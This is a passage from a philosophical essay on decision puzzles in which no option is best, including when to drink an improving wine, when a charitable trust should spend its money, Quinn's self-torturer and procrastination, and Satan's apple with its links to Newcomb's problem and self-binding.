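Thinking about later choices explains Donald's mistake, but it doesn't tell the wine owner when to drink. Suppose the owner always predicts their later choices correctly and always picks the best act given them. Reaching year 11 with the bottle unopened is then worth at least as much as the wine is that year, since the owner could drink it. That is more than the wine is worth in year 10, so the owner waits in year 10. The same reasoning applies every year, so the owner never drinks and reaching year 11 is worth nothing, which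 contradicts the first step. The sophisticated agent with the postponed pleasure had four stable schedules to choose from, but the wine owner has none, even if they can randomise. If drinking in year 10 is the owner's best choice, that is only because they would choose badly in year 11.

In a related puzzle, the devil's offer, the payoff cannot grow without limit. Someone in Hell may gamble once for a place in Heaven, and the odds improve with each day they wait. If Heaven has infinite value, any improvement in the odds outweighs another day of torture, so they should always wait. One commenter on Crooked Timber's *Gambling with the devil* (2003) would wait about five days but does not claim that this is rational.

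If Heaven has finite value, gambling on day 5 can be best. Suppose the chance of winning on day t is 1 − (1/2)ᵗ. Waiting from day 4 to day 5 raises the chance by 1/32, and waiting another day raises it by 1/64. Day 5 is therefore best for anyone who would endure more than 32 extra days in Hell to be certain of escaping, but not as many as 64. Here the limit on utility does help, because each extra day in Hell is equally bad while the gain from waiting shrinks towards zero.

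### When risk or discounting gives a best date

The wine also has a best date if the bottle might break. Suppose the wine's quality is t units after t years, and the bottle has a 5 percent chance of breaking each year. An owner who reaches year t with the bottle intact can drink the wine for t units, or wait a year for an expected 0.95 × (t + 1) units. Waiting is better before year 19. In year 19 both options are worth 19 units, and from year 20 drinking is better. The best plan is therefore to drink the wine in year 19 or 20.

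| Planned year | Chance that the bottle survives | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 3.9 |
| 10 | 60% | 6.0 |
| 19 | 38% | 7.17 |
| 20 | 36% | 7.17 |
| 30 | 21% | 6.4 |
| 60 | 5% | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6 |

An owner who follows the best plan loses the bottle more often than not, but no other plan does better on average. The risk of loss ensures that a best plan exists because it makes plans to drink very late almost worthless. As the planned date gets later, the plan's value approaches a level no higher than that of never drinking.

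The same arithmetic applies to an unbreakable bottle if the owner uses an annual discount factor of 0.95. The owner should wait as long as the wine will improve by more than about 5.3 percent over the next year.

| Value of the wine after t years | Best year with a discount factor of 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 1 − (1/2)ᵗ | 4 |
| t | 19 or 20 |
| t² | 39 |
| 1.03ᵗ | 0 (drink immediately) |
| 1.10ᵗ | None |

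None of these wines has a best year without discounting. Discounting gives a best year to any wine whose value has an upper limit, because its percentage growth eventually becomes negligible, and even to a wine that improves with the square of its age. But a wine that improves by 10 percent a year always gains more from another year than the discounting takes away, so it has no best year. A 5 percent risk of breaking each year wouldn't give it one either, since 1.10 × 0.95 is more than 1. An owner who kept waiting would then be in the same position as the coin player, and the bottle would break with probability 1.

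Discounting is also a less convincing repair than risk. The chance of breakage is a fact about the bottle, whereas the discount factor is supposed to describe what the owner cares about. If the wine gains one unit a year, a factor of 0.99 makes year 99 or 100 the best time to drink it, and a factor of 0.999 makes it year 999 or 1,000. An owner who doesn't mind when they drink has no reason to adopt any such factor except to get an answer.

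Casper applies the point to reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from rewards. Many such systems estimate the value of a situation from the reward it brings and the discounted value of the next one. If expected rewards grow faster than the discounting shrinks them, the sum of discounted rewards does not converge.

Finite estimates can also mislead. Suppose the wine is worth 1 − (1/2)ᵗ in year t, without discounting. An estimate of 1 for the unopened bottle is consistent from each year to the next, and a patient owner can get as close to 1 as they like. But an agent that waits whenever the estimate exceeds the wine's present quality never opens the bottle and gets 0.

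### When should a charitable trust spend its money?

As a realistic variant of these cases, Arntzenius and colleagues cite Landesman's (1995) puzzle about when a charitable trust should spend its money. Suppose a trust has $1 million, earns 5 percent a year above inflation, and does good in proportion to what it spends. It can spend $1 million now, about $11.5 million in fifty years or about $131 million in a century. Each year of waiting lets it do 5 percent more good, but if it always waits, it never helps anyone.

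Spending only the annual return does not avoid the problem. The trust could then give away $50,000 every year forever, but if it skips one year's gift, it can give $52,500 in every later year. The extra $2,500 a year makes up for the missed gift after twenty years, and everything after that is a gain. If the trust gives the same weight to all future years, it should skip this year's gift, and next year it will have the same reason to skip again.

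Risk leads to a more extreme result for the trust than for the wine owner, because the trust should either keep waiting or spend everything now. If the trust has a 2 percent chance each year of losing everything in a collapse, waiting is still better, because 1.05 × 0.98 is about 1.03. If the chance is above about 4.8 percent, the trust should spend everything now. At the break-even point, every date is equally good, so the trust could wait every year without any single decision being a mistake, and still never spend anything.

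An intermediate date can be best only if something changes over time. NCFP's *Considering the Question of Perpetuity* (1999) suggests that AIDS research or global warming might need money immediately, while scholarships, or health care and housing for the poor, might deserve prolonged support. Suppose the cost of dealing with a problem rises 3 percent a year for a decade and 8 percent a year after that. A trust that earns 5 percent a year should wait ten years and then spend everything.

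The Aspen Institute reports that only 8 to 10 percent of foundations decide to close. A foundation that stays open can make grants every year, so this figure is not evidence of endless delay. Some donors set an end date, and the Capital Research Center (1998) gives the Julius Rosenwald Fund and the Lucille P. Markey Charitable Trust as examples. A binding end date ensures that the money gets spent, but it does not settle Landesman's question, because if waiting always does more good, a trust that closes after 26 years is better than one that closes after 25.

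### Choosing when nothing is best

Arntzenius and colleagues discuss the same difficulty in a case where God lets someone choose any finite lifespan. If the value of a longer life has an upper limit, they suggest the vague guideline of picking a large number. This works well for the wine that is worth 1 − (1/2)ᵗ. An owner who drinks it in year 20 loses less than a millionth of a unit compared with any later date, so the choice among large numbers hardly matters.

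If the value grows without limit, as Arntzenius and colleagues accept, the guideline is empty unless someone sets a threshold. A wine that gains one unit a year is worth 1,000 in year 1,000 and twice that in year 2,000, so no date comes close to being as good as possible. In the coin game, someone who picks a large number of tosses will almost certainly leave with nothing.

The owner could instead decide what would be good enough. If 0.99 is enough, they drink the bounded wine in year 7, when it first passes that level. People usually settle for good enough because looking for something better takes time and effort. This reason doesn't apply to the wine owner, who already knows that year 8 is better and loses nothing by waiting. They could just as easily set the standard at 0.999, so choosing a standard raises the same problem as choosing a date. Setting a standard does at least guarantee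 that they drink the wine.

Pollock himself came to reject the search for optimal choices, arguing in *Plans And Decisions* (2005) that rational decision-making cannot aim to find an optimal plan, and that deciding never ends and has no precise target. In his view, an agent should adopt good plans and improve them when it finds better ones. This is sensible advice for someone who may never find the best plan, but it does not work for the wine unless something limits the revisions. An owner who plans to drink the wine in year 10 can improve the plan by changing it to year 11, then to year 12, and so on, and an owner who makes every such improvement never drinks it.

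Arntzenius and colleagues propose that when there is no upper limit, we should only rank the choices and stop asking which one is rational. Asking for two years of life is better than asking for one, and asking for three is better still. Applied to whole policies for the wine, the ranking puts never drinking it at the bottom, which is the result we want. It also avoids the conclusion that all the owner's choices are equally irrational. But it doesn't help the owner pick a date, because for every date there is a later one that ranks higher.

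Arntzenius and colleagues accept that it is puzzling why someone would ask for one lifespan rather than another, but they don't think the puzzle is new. They compare it to Buridan's ass, a donkey that stands between two equally attractive bales of hay and will go to one of them before it starves. The comparison explains how an agent can choose without a deciding reason. It does less to justify the choice, because the donkey's bales are tied for best and it loses nothing by taking either, whereas the wine owner always takes something worse than they could have had.

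The owner can also leave the date to chance, using a method from the St. Petersburg game. In that game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains that each possible result adds $1 to the expected winnings, so the total is infinite. If the wine gains one unit of quality a year, the owner can toss a coin in years 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and drink the wine the first time the coin lands heads. The owner then eventually drinks the wine with probability 1, and its expected quality is infinite, which is higher than its quality on any fixed date.

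The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the owner drinks in year 2 half the time and waits beyond year 1,000 only about one time in five hundred. The plan is also not the best one, since waiting one more year after the coin lands heads always gives a better wine. Both plans have infinite expected value, so comparing their expected values does not show this improvement. In the tripling game, a player who tosses once and then quits with probability 1/3 after each win also has an infinite expected payoff, but leaves with nothing three times out of four. For the bounded wine, randomising gains nothing, because for any random plan, some fixed date is better.

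The coin does not remove the temptation to wait either. If it lands heads in year 2, the owner can have a wine worth 2 units now or start a new series of tosses with an infinite expected value. Waiting has the higher expected value whenever the coin lands heads, because any actual wine has a finite value. Casper describes the same trap for an agent that can give up its winnings from one St. Petersburg game, and pay a fee, to play another. The agent always prefers to play again, so it never keeps what it wins. Randomising therefore leads the owner to open the bottle only if the owner drinks when the coin lands heads, even though waiting still looks better.

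## The self-torturer: small steps that are each preferred

The wine owner has no best year for drinking because there is always another year to come, but an agent can also lack a best option when the number of options is finite. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Warren Quinn (1990) imagines someone, the self-torturer, who agrees to wear a portable medical device that sends an electric current through his body. The dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and starts at 0. At the start of each week, he may try out the settings and compare them, after which the dial returns to where it was. He then either leaves it there or moves it up by one setting, which earns him $10,000. He can never move it back down.

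The self-torturer cannot feel any difference between neighbouring settings, but he can tell apart settings that are far enough from each other. If he moves up every week, he reaches setting 1,000 after about nineteen years. He then has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would gladly return all the money to have the device switched off.

### Preferences that run in a circle

The self-torturer prefers setting 1 to setting 0, because it feels the same and pays $10,000 more. For the same reason he prefers 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000. But he also prefers 0 to 1,000. His preferences are therefore intransitive, meaning that he can prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. Like the person choosing among three jobs, he cannot rank his options from best to worst.

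As with the wine, for every option there is another that the agent prefers. The wine owner can rank all the drinking dates, but the ranking has no top. The self-torturer has a finite number of settings, and a finite ranking always has a top, so his difficulty must be that his preferences don't rank the settings at all. A deadline doesn't help him as it helps the agent at the button, who does well by waiting until the last step, because the last step is the one he most needs to avoid. He also has plainly acceptable places to stop, such as a setting with mild discomfort and a few million dollars. White (2015) concludes in *The Problem of Self-Torture* that a solution must explain both why going all the way is irrational and how it can be rational to stop earlier, when the next setting always looks better.

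A numerical example shows how such preferences can arise. Suppose that $10,000 counts as 1 unit and that living at setting n is as bad as losing n²/600 units. The self-torturer cannot feel the difference between settings up to 50 apart, so he compares them by money alone. He compares settings further apart by both money and pain. He then prefers 350 to 300 and 400 to 350. But he prefers 300 to 400, because the extra 100 units of money do not make up for about 117 units of extra pain.

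A sophisticated agent with these preferences avoids the worst outcome. From any setting between 950 and 999, he would go on to 1,000, which feels the same and pays more. At 949 he would stop, because he can feel that 1,000 is worse. By the same reasoning, he would stop at every 51st setting below that, down to 337 and 286. From any setting below 286, he prefers to go on to 286, and he stops there because he foresees that if he moved to 287, he would continue to 337.

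However, if the dial had one more setting at the top, he would stop at 287 instead. As with the postponed pleasure, a distant end point determines what he does now. The calculation also requires exact preferences, which Quinn's self-torturer does not have. In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore quotes Quinn as saying that there is no identifiable first setting that the self-torturer likes less than 0, and no identifiable first setting at which his preferences become unclear.

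### A book put off one day at a time

Quinn thought most people resemble the self-torturer in some way. One more bite of food gives pleasure and doesn't make anyone look fatter, but very many bites do. He suggested that a similar connection may hold between "pleasurable moments of idleness and wasted lives" (quoted in Futility Closet, *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, 2013).

Suppose a writer has 1,000 days to produce a book and decides each morning whether to work or take the day off. A book that took 700 days of work would not be noticeably better than one that took 699. Whatever the writer does on the other days, taking today off is pleasant and does no noticeable harm. But if the writer takes every day off, there will be no book, and they would rather have worked every day.

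Unlike Akerlof, the writer doesn't need to be present-biased or have changing preferences. The writer also doesn't need a false belief about later choices. In the button case, waiting is worthwhile only if the agent will press later, whereas the writer's day off seems harmless however many others follow it. White makes the same point about a doughnut shop on the way to the train, where one more doughnut makes practically no difference to health, however many one has eaten or will eat.

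This complicates the definition of procrastination. Heath and Anderson, in *Procrastination and the Extended Will*, count a delay as procrastination only if the agent knows that it will make things worse and has reason to expect to regret it. Leaving the dishes until the food has hardened is an example. A year off from the book also meets this definition, but a single day off does not, because the writer can expect no noticeable harm from it.

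Similar reasoning can block policies that would work only in combination. The University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) gives the example of a small increase in British aviation taxes, which might put some people out of work while making a negligible difference to the climate. It argues that judging each such policy in isolation is a mistake, as is judging each turn of the dial that way.

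### Detecting differences that no one can feel

One response is to deny that a rational person would have the self-torturer's preferences. Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, argue that the self-torturer can detect small differences in pain indirectly. They suppose that he tries the settings many times in different orders and describes each one as "not painful", "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on. He describes 0 and 1,000 differently, so how often he uses each description must change between some neighbouring settings. He might call one setting moderately painful 3.7 percent of the time and the next one 4 percent of the time. This gives him evidence that the second setting hurts more, even though he cannot feel the difference when he compares them directly. He should therefore expect slightly more pain as he moves up, and at some point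 he should expect the extra pain to outweigh the extra $10,000.

Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, compares the self-torturer's problem to the economics of pollution. The first units of pollution may do society more good than harm, but at some level the next unit does more harm than good, and the best amount is just below that level. Likewise, each further $10,000 is worth less to someone who already has millions, so the self-torturer has a best setting even if he cannot tell exactly where it is.

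Simple addition supports this view. In the numerical example, the pain at setting 1,000 is as bad as losing 1,667 units, and the money is worth only 1,000. If the pain of the whole series is the sum of the pain added at each step, some steps must add more pain than the 1 unit of money they bring is worth. Every step after 300 does, so 300 is the best setting. If this is right, each step past 300 is a mistake, and so is each day off once a day's work would add more to the book than the day off is worth. The fault then lies in preferences that treat small losses as zero.

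Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, raise several objections. The self-torturer may care only about how he feels now, in which case it doesn't matter how he would describe the same setting on other occasions. The puzzle also doesn't require neighbouring settings to feel identical. It seems reasonable to accept slightly more pain for a large sum of money, and also to prefer poverty to lasting agony.

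Tenenbaum and Raffman also describe a smoker whose cigarettes do no hidden, cumulative damage. Each cigarette has the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. If the chance is 1 in 50,000, someone who smokes ten a day for forty years has about a 95 percent chance of getting it. If each cigarette also gives the same pleasure, the smoker faces the same choice every time. Standard theory then seems to allow only smoking every cigarette or none, yet smoking a few and stopping seems reasonable.

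Their most direct challenge concerns choices that will not recur. Barry has mild chronic back pain, and some scientists make him a one-time offer of $100,000 for an injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse. Tenenbaum and Raffman hold that Barry may take the money, however bad his back already is, and is arguably required to. Their general principle, "non-segmentation", is that a rational self-torturer must stop before the end of the series but may take any single step if it is the only one on offer. If some steps do more harm than good, as Arntzenius and McCarthy argue, it would be wrong to take those steps even once.

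Budolfson describes the same conflict for someone who starts at the best setting and can move up only once. Taking the $10,000 may seem reasonable because the gain is significant and the extra pain is not, but a rule of always accepting such trades would also approve every step to 1,000. The defender of standard theory can therefore maintain that the person should refuse, provided that tiny differences in pain do add up. Tenenbaum and Raffman's examples make that refusal look strange, but they do not explain where the rest of the pain comes from if no step adds a significant amount.

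### Choosing a stopping point and keeping to it

Quinn accepts the circular preferences and advises the self-torturer to choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it. To find one, the self-torturer can compare settings far enough apart that the differences are clear. White adopts Erik Carlson's rule of stopping at the highest setting that one prefers to every lower one. In the numerical example this is 325, since the self-torturer likes 326 less than 275. If his preferences are too vague for that, he can apply the rule to every hundredth setting and stop at 300.

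When he reaches 300, he still prefers 301. Quinn replies that a reasonable strategy is still binding if he correctly anticipated all the facts when he chose it, including facts about his preferences. The self-torturer knew from the start that he would want to go on, so reaching 300 gives him no new reason to change his plan. On this view, the step that breaks the plan is a mistake, and so is a day off that breaks the writer's schedule.

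Tenenbaum and Raffman ask what is wrong with someone who plans to stop at setting 25 but stops at 26. That person has more money and cannot feel any extra pain. The philosopher Michael Bratman answers that anyone who abandons the plan should expect to regret it, because they will probably continue to the last setting. But Tenenbaum and Raffman point out that a rational person who knows the last setting is unacceptable has good reason to expect to stop before it. Bratman's answer works best for people who know from experience that they would keep a second plan no better than the first.

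White objects that Quinn's answer doesn't cover someone who never makes a plan. This person assumes he will stop before the pain gets too bad, takes the money every week and ends up in agony. He has clearly gone wrong, even though he has broken no plan. Failing to plan cannot be the whole mistake, because someone equally careless might happen to stop in time.

White therefore proposes that the self-torturer may take a step only if it could have been part of a plan that was reasonable to adopt at the start, whether or not he adopted one. Combined with Carlson's rule, this proposal makes 325 the limit in the example. Likewise, a day off is a mistake if no sensible schedule for the book would have included both it and the days the writer has already taken off. Someone may still accept a single isolated offer, because the reasonable plan depends on which options were available at the start.

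Portmore objects that White does not explain why a hypothetical plan should matter to someone who cares only about money and pain. White's defence is that the self-torturer could foresee the whole series, and so is responsible for it as well as for each step. That explains why we would blame him for ending up at 1,000, but it is less clear that it gives him a reason to refuse the next $10,000.

### Projects that no single day can ruin

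Tenenbaum and Raffman think it is a mistake to search for the mistaken step. They begin with what they call vague projects, such as writing a book. The author must do a great deal of work, but there is no exact amount that is enough, and no particular moment of work is necessary. In their example, an author spends a Sunday afternoon reading the newspaper. The author considers reading one more article, but goes back to writing solely because the book needs to get done. The author later sees that the book would have been finished anyway, but has no reason to regret the decision.

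A vague project comes with one requirement and many permissions. Over the whole period, the author must do enough to complete an acceptable book. At any moment, the author may work on it even if something else looks better when judged by itself. Without such permissions, the author could never meet the requirement. But the author is not required to work at four o'clock that Sunday or at any other particular time.

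Buying milk on the way home is different, because a person who has passed six of the seven shops on the route must stop at the last one. Writing a book has no such last chance, so the author can fail by taking too many days off, and be irrational for doing so, without any one day off being irrational. Tenenbaum and Raffman call this "top-down irrationality". The self-torturer has two such projects, making money and living a life fairly free of pain. Refusing every offer would ruin the first and accepting every offer would ruin the second, but no single choice would ruin either. Tenenbaum returns to the puzzle in *Rational Powers in Action III* on the Brains Blog, where he also rejects the idea that there must be a last moment at which someone can stop listening to the radio without spoiling their baking.

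This explains why a one-off offer like Barry's injection is different. The injection is not part of a series that threatens his project of living without much pain, so the project does not make it permissible for him to refuse. Tenenbaum and Raffman also imagine a self-torturer who remembers none of the earlier steps and has no reason to expect more. He seems rational at every step, even though he ends up in agony. The ordinary self-torturer does not seem rational at every step, because he knows that he is making a series of choices.

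White argues that the permissions need limits. Suppose a nearby power station is leaking radiation, and an author can leave the office and continue an article safely at home. Writing is part of a vague project, but that does not make it reasonable to stay. White suggests that one should not reject an option that would substantially advance one project in favor of an option that makes no noticeable difference to any project. But under this principle, it seems that the self-torturer should also take the $10,000 every week, since stopping now makes no difference that he can feel.

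Portmore complains that the theory does not determine whether the self-torturer may move up in a given week. Tenenbaum and Raffman would reply that someone who takes a break from an important memo to browse the web usually just stops in time, without working out the last safe second. Many people do, but procrastinators are those who do not stop in time. They can learn from the theory that their year was irrational, but not which day to start.

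### When the better step is not the right one

Portmore accepts that moving up is always better by the self-torturer's preferences, but denies that the self-torturer always ought to move up. His argument starts from two ways of judging the first step, which lead to contradictory conclusions. If we judge it by what the self-torturer could do next, he should take it, because he could then stop at 1, which he prefers to 0. The same reasoning applies at every setting, so if he always does what he should, he will end up at 1,000. He should therefore refuse the first step if we judge it by what he would do next.

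To avoid the contradiction, Portmore adds the condition that it is never true that a person ought to do something they can do only by responding badly to their reasons. Suppose a study shows that people who take vitamins live longer, but gives no evidence that the vitamins are the cause. The belief that vitamins prolong life might be true, and might even benefit someone who held it, but a person ought not to form it if they could do so only by confusing correlation with cause.

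Suppose someone called Quinton has resolved to stop at 50 and has reached it. He could go on to 51 by accident, but he can't choose to do that. He could also go on by reconsidering his resolution because he wants another $10,000, but he made the resolution precisely to prevent that desire from changing his mind. Portmore holds that a person has decisive reason not to let such a desire make them reconsider a properly made resolution unless something relevant has changed. So Quinton ought not to move to 51, although he would be better off there.

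Someone who never makes a resolution can also go wrong. Portmore requires the self-torturer to resolve to stop at a particular acceptable setting as soon as continuing without a resolution would risk going too far. Until then, he may move up with only a vague plan. Similarly, a day off is a mistake if the writer breaks a proper resolution by taking it, or takes it after failing to make a resolution when one was needed. Other days off are not mistakes.

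Portmore's argument depends heavily on the rule against reconsidering, which Portmore supports mainly by its intuitive appeal. Portmore grants that Quinton should take a pill if it would cause him to reconsider and go on to 51. It is then hard to see why turning the dial without the pill would be so wrong. The rule is more convincing for people who tend to go too far once they reconsider, but Portmore does not use that tendency to defend it.

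### Judging outcomes as good or terrible

Andreou explains procrastination in terms of both changing preferences and stable ones that form a loop. Her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses the self-torturer to show how stable preferences can lead someone to an unacceptable outcome. In an earlier article that Portmore discusses, Andreou argues that whether an act serves an agent's concerns depends on the course of action it belongs to. For example, a day off can be harmless as part of a short holiday but harmful as part of a wasted year. Portmore objects that this does not help someone deciding what to do today, because the larger course of action does not yet exist.

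Andreou (2015), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, argues that the usual description of the puzzle is misleading. On that description, a series of rational choices takes the self-torturer to an option he likes less than the one he started with. But for every setting there is another that he prefers, so even a sensible person who stops early ends up at a setting he likes less than some other. Ending at 1,000 therefore cannot be wrong only because the self-torturer prefers 0.

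Her later book, *Choosing Well* (2023), adds that people also sort outcomes into categories, such as terrible, good and fantastic. To be rational, the self-torturer must stop at a setting in the best category available to him, even though he will prefer another setting to the one he chooses. The boundaries between categories are vague, so no single step clearly takes him from good to bad. On this view too, one day off need not be a mistake, but a series of days off is irrational if it foreseeably leaves the writer with a terrible result when a good one was available.

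Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, replies that the categories may be unnecessary. If the self-torturer judges the whole series, he can use a rule based on preferences alone. The rule excludes option A if he prefers some option B both to A and to every option he likes less than A. In the numerical example, he prefers setting 1,000 only to the settings from 950 to 999. He prefers setting 300 to all of those and to 1,000, so the rule excludes 1,000. The rule leaves only the settings from 275 to 375, and he doesn't have to label them good.

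Thoma does not conclude that preferences are the final standard. A preference between two settings is a person's attempt to weigh the things they care about, here money and pain, and they can weigh them wrongly. If the self-torturer's preference for each next step is such an error, Arntzenius and McCarthy are right that he should revise it.

Budolfson doubts that any of these theories would help a real self-torturer much. Trying a setting for a few minutes would not show him what living with that pain for years is like, or how much a fortune would make up for it. At setting 0, he could not tell where the good range lies, and he might recognise it only after passing most of it. A writer who has finished other books is better placed, because they have some idea of how many days a book takes.

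## Satan's apple: judging single acts or whole policies

One can blame the self-torturer's outcome on his circular preferences. Arntzenius and colleagues devised a puzzle in which an agent with consistent preferences correctly predicts its own conduct and still ruins itself through choices that each look right. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many slices, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Eve may take any she likes. She keeps whatever she takes, but she must leave the Garden of Eden if and only if she takes infinitely many slices. She cares most about staying in the Garden and, after that, about eating as much apple as possible.

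Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, gives a numerical version of the case. Slice 1 is half the apple, slice 2 is half of what remains, and so on. To Eve, each slice is worth the fraction of the apple it contains, and she loses 10 units if she leaves the Garden. Satan offers the slices one at a time, halving the interval between offers each time, so he has offered them all within two minutes.

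| Slices Eve takes | Share of the apple | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| The first | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The first ten | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Every even-numbered slice | 0.333 | −9.667 |
| All but the first | 0.5 | −9.5 |
| All | 1 | −9 |

Satan advises Eve to consider one slice at a time. If she takes finitely many of the others, taking slice 1 gives her more apple and she can still stay in the Garden. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she will have to leave anyway, and slice 1 still gives her more apple. So she is half a unit better off with slice 1 whatever she does about the rest. The same reasoning applies to every other slice, so Eve takes them all and has to leave the Garden.

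### Choosing all the slices at once

Suppose first that Eve makes a single decision about which set of slices to take. One option dominates another if it is better whatever else happens. Taking slice 1 dominates refusing it, so Satan infers that a rational choice must include slice 1.

Arntzenius and colleagues reply that this inference works only when the number of options is finite. They imagine someone dressing for a party who owns green trousers that improve every outfit. If there are finitely many outfits, at least one is best, and any best outfit must include the green trousers, because switching to them would improve any outfit without them. But Eve has no best set of slices, because she can improve any finite set by adding a slice, and any infinite set is worse than taking nothing.

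If the apple had only ten slices and Eve were penalized for taking all ten, taking slice 10 would not dominate refusing it, because she would do better to refuse it if she had taken the other nine. With infinitely many slices, no single slice can turn a finite set into an infinite one, so taking any one slice never affects whether Eve is expelled from the Garden. Pruss (2022) makes the related point that the overall outcome is not just the sum of the outcomes of Eve's individual decisions.

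If Eve decides all at once, she should therefore ignore Satan's argument and take some large finite number of slices. A larger number would always have been slightly better, but she can stay in the Garden.

### Choosing slice by slice

If Eve has to decide about each slice as Satan offers it, she has no single decision in which to choose a set. The argument that she should take every slice then has three premises:

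1. Whatever Eve does about the other slices, she is better off taking this one.
2. Eve cannot bind herself, and she is certain that her present choice has no influence on her later ones.
3. Rationality applies only to single choices, so a series of rational choices cannot be irrational as a whole.

Given the first two premises, causal decision theory requires Eve to take whichever slice is in front of her. The third premise rules out the reply that she was right to take each slice but irrational to take them all. Arntzenius and colleagues accept the conclusion that rationality requires Eve to lose the Garden. They hold that she suffers because she cannot bind herself, not because she is irrational.

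Foresight does not help Eve, though it helps the agents in some similar puzzles. In "Rouble trouble", a bank repeatedly gives a player ten numbered roubles on condition that the player burns the lowest-numbered one they hold. The player gains nine roubles each time, but if the bank makes infinitely many offers within an hour, the player ends up with none, because every rouble is eventually burned. A player who expects to accept infinitely many later offers should see that the present one is worthless, because its roubles will burn too. Eve keeps every slice she takes, so even if she is certain to take all the others, she does better to take this one. She can ruin herself without any false belief, unlike the agent at the button, which can wait forever only if it wrongly expects to press later.

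Eve's dilemma depends on Satan continuing to make offers after she refuses one. Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, uses a version in which the first refusal ends the offers. Eve should then refuse the present slice and stay in the Garden if she expects to take every later one, but take it if she expects to stop later. Neither expectation is stable, for the same reason that no drinking date is stable for the wine owner. Taking the slice is better whatever she expects only when a refusal leaves the later offers open.

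### Links between one slice and the next

Suppose Eve believes that taking slice 1 would cause her to take all the others, and that refusing it would cause her to refuse them all. She should then refuse it, since getting nothing is better than losing 9. Arntzenius and colleagues accept this, but note that the causal link would have to be extremely reliable, a point they credit to Jamie Dreier.

Suppose that after refusing slice 1, Eve has an independent one in ten million chance of taking each later slice. She has about a 90 percent chance of refusing the next million slices, but over infinitely many offers she will take infinitely many slices with probability 1. Refusing slice 1 therefore does not keep her in the Garden, so she should have taken it. A small independent chance of pressing helps the forgetful agent at the button because it has to press only once, but Eve has to eventually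 stop taking slices for good.

Eve can keep the Garden only if her chances of giving in at each slice add up to a finite total. If her chance started at one in ten million and halved with each slice, her chance of ever giving in would be at most two in ten million. But if the chance stayed the same at every slice, she would lose the Garden, however small that chance was. The same holds for any method of binding that might fail independently at each slice.

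Each of Eve's choices might also be evidence about the others. To make their conclusion easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with infinitely many advisers who all want what is best for her. They sit in separate cubicles, and each decides about one slice. Adviser 37 cannot influence the others and can treat their decisions as already made, so the best advice is to take slice 37. Every adviser reasons this way, so Eve takes every slice and loses the Garden.

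However, if adviser 37 thinks the other advisers are similar, refusing the slice is evidence that they will refuse theirs. Evidential decision theory counts this as a reason to refuse, but Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal decision theorists, do not. If Eve's choices give her no evidence about each other, as Meacham assumes, evidential and causal decision theory both lead her to take every slice.

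Even when the choices are strong evidence for each other, Eve may do less well than she could. An adviser who is certain that all the others will give the same advice expects Eve to get 0 units if they all tell her to refuse and −9 if they all tell her to take the slice. Every adviser therefore tells her to refuse, and she gets no apple. They could do better by following the rule "take the slice if its number is 100 or less". Adviser 101 would then have an evidential reason to follow the rule only if breaking it were evidence that infinitely many others would break it too.

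### Two senses of binding

Arntzenius and colleagues hold that Eve's only problem is that she cannot bind herself. Meacham distinguishes two things that being able to bind oneself could mean. An agent might have extra acts available, each leading directly to the result of some complete plan. Eve could then perform an act at the start that gave her the first hundred slices and no others. Or the agent might have the same acts as before but enough willpower to carry out any plan it makes.

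Only the extra acts help an agent that always follows standard decision theory. Even with perfect willpower, Eve could plan to stop after slice 100, but the theory would still require her to take slice 101, so she could keep to her plan only by violating the theory.

Meacham finds that the defence of Eve's choices relies on a general principle, which he calls the Binding Principle, that a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents that cannot bind themselves. Arntzenius and colleagues confirmed to him that this was their position. He then shows that the principle makes it harder to defend causal decision theory elsewhere.

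In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and another containing $1,000. A highly reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty. Causal decision theory favours taking both boxes, since the choice cannot affect what is in them. Evidential decision theory favours taking only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that it contains $1 million. Agents that follow the evidential theory usually end up much richer, and its defenders cite this as support for it.

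Causal theorists reply that the evidential theory also makes agents poor in some cases. If both boxes are transparent, both theories favour taking both, so agents that follow either theory usually get only $1,000. Arntzenius describes an agent that bets on ten baseball games, in each of which the Yankees have a 90 percent chance of beating the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells the agent whether its bet will win. In either case the Red Sox bet has the better payoff, so an evidential agent always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of $7 over the ten games. A causal agent ignores the prediction, bets on the Yankees and makes an average of $7.

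If evidential agents could bind themselves, they would avoid both losses by committing to take one box before they saw inside, and to bet on the Yankees before they heard the prediction. Under the Binding Principle, then, these cases do not count against the evidential theory. But if the predictor in the original problem made its prediction before the agent was born, a causal agent cannot become rich by binding itself, because it cannot influence the prediction. Causal theorists who use the principle to defend their theory in the apple case therefore lose two replies in Newcomb's problem.

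The principle would also excuse pointless delay. A man believes that Death has predicted whether he will be in Damascus or Aleppo and is waiting there. He starts halfway between the cities, an hour from each, and jackals will eat him if he is still in the desert at nightfall, five hours away. Whenever he walks towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so under causal decision theory he should turn back. He wanders for four hours, tired and thirsty, before going to the nearer city. If he could bind himself to a choice, he would pick a city and walk straight there.

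### Why Meacham rejects the principle

Meacham argues that giving an agent the power to bind itself changes the decision problem, so a theory's success in the new problem does not excuse its results in the old one. Omniscience would also help agents avoid disasters, but a theory must still work well for agents who lack it.

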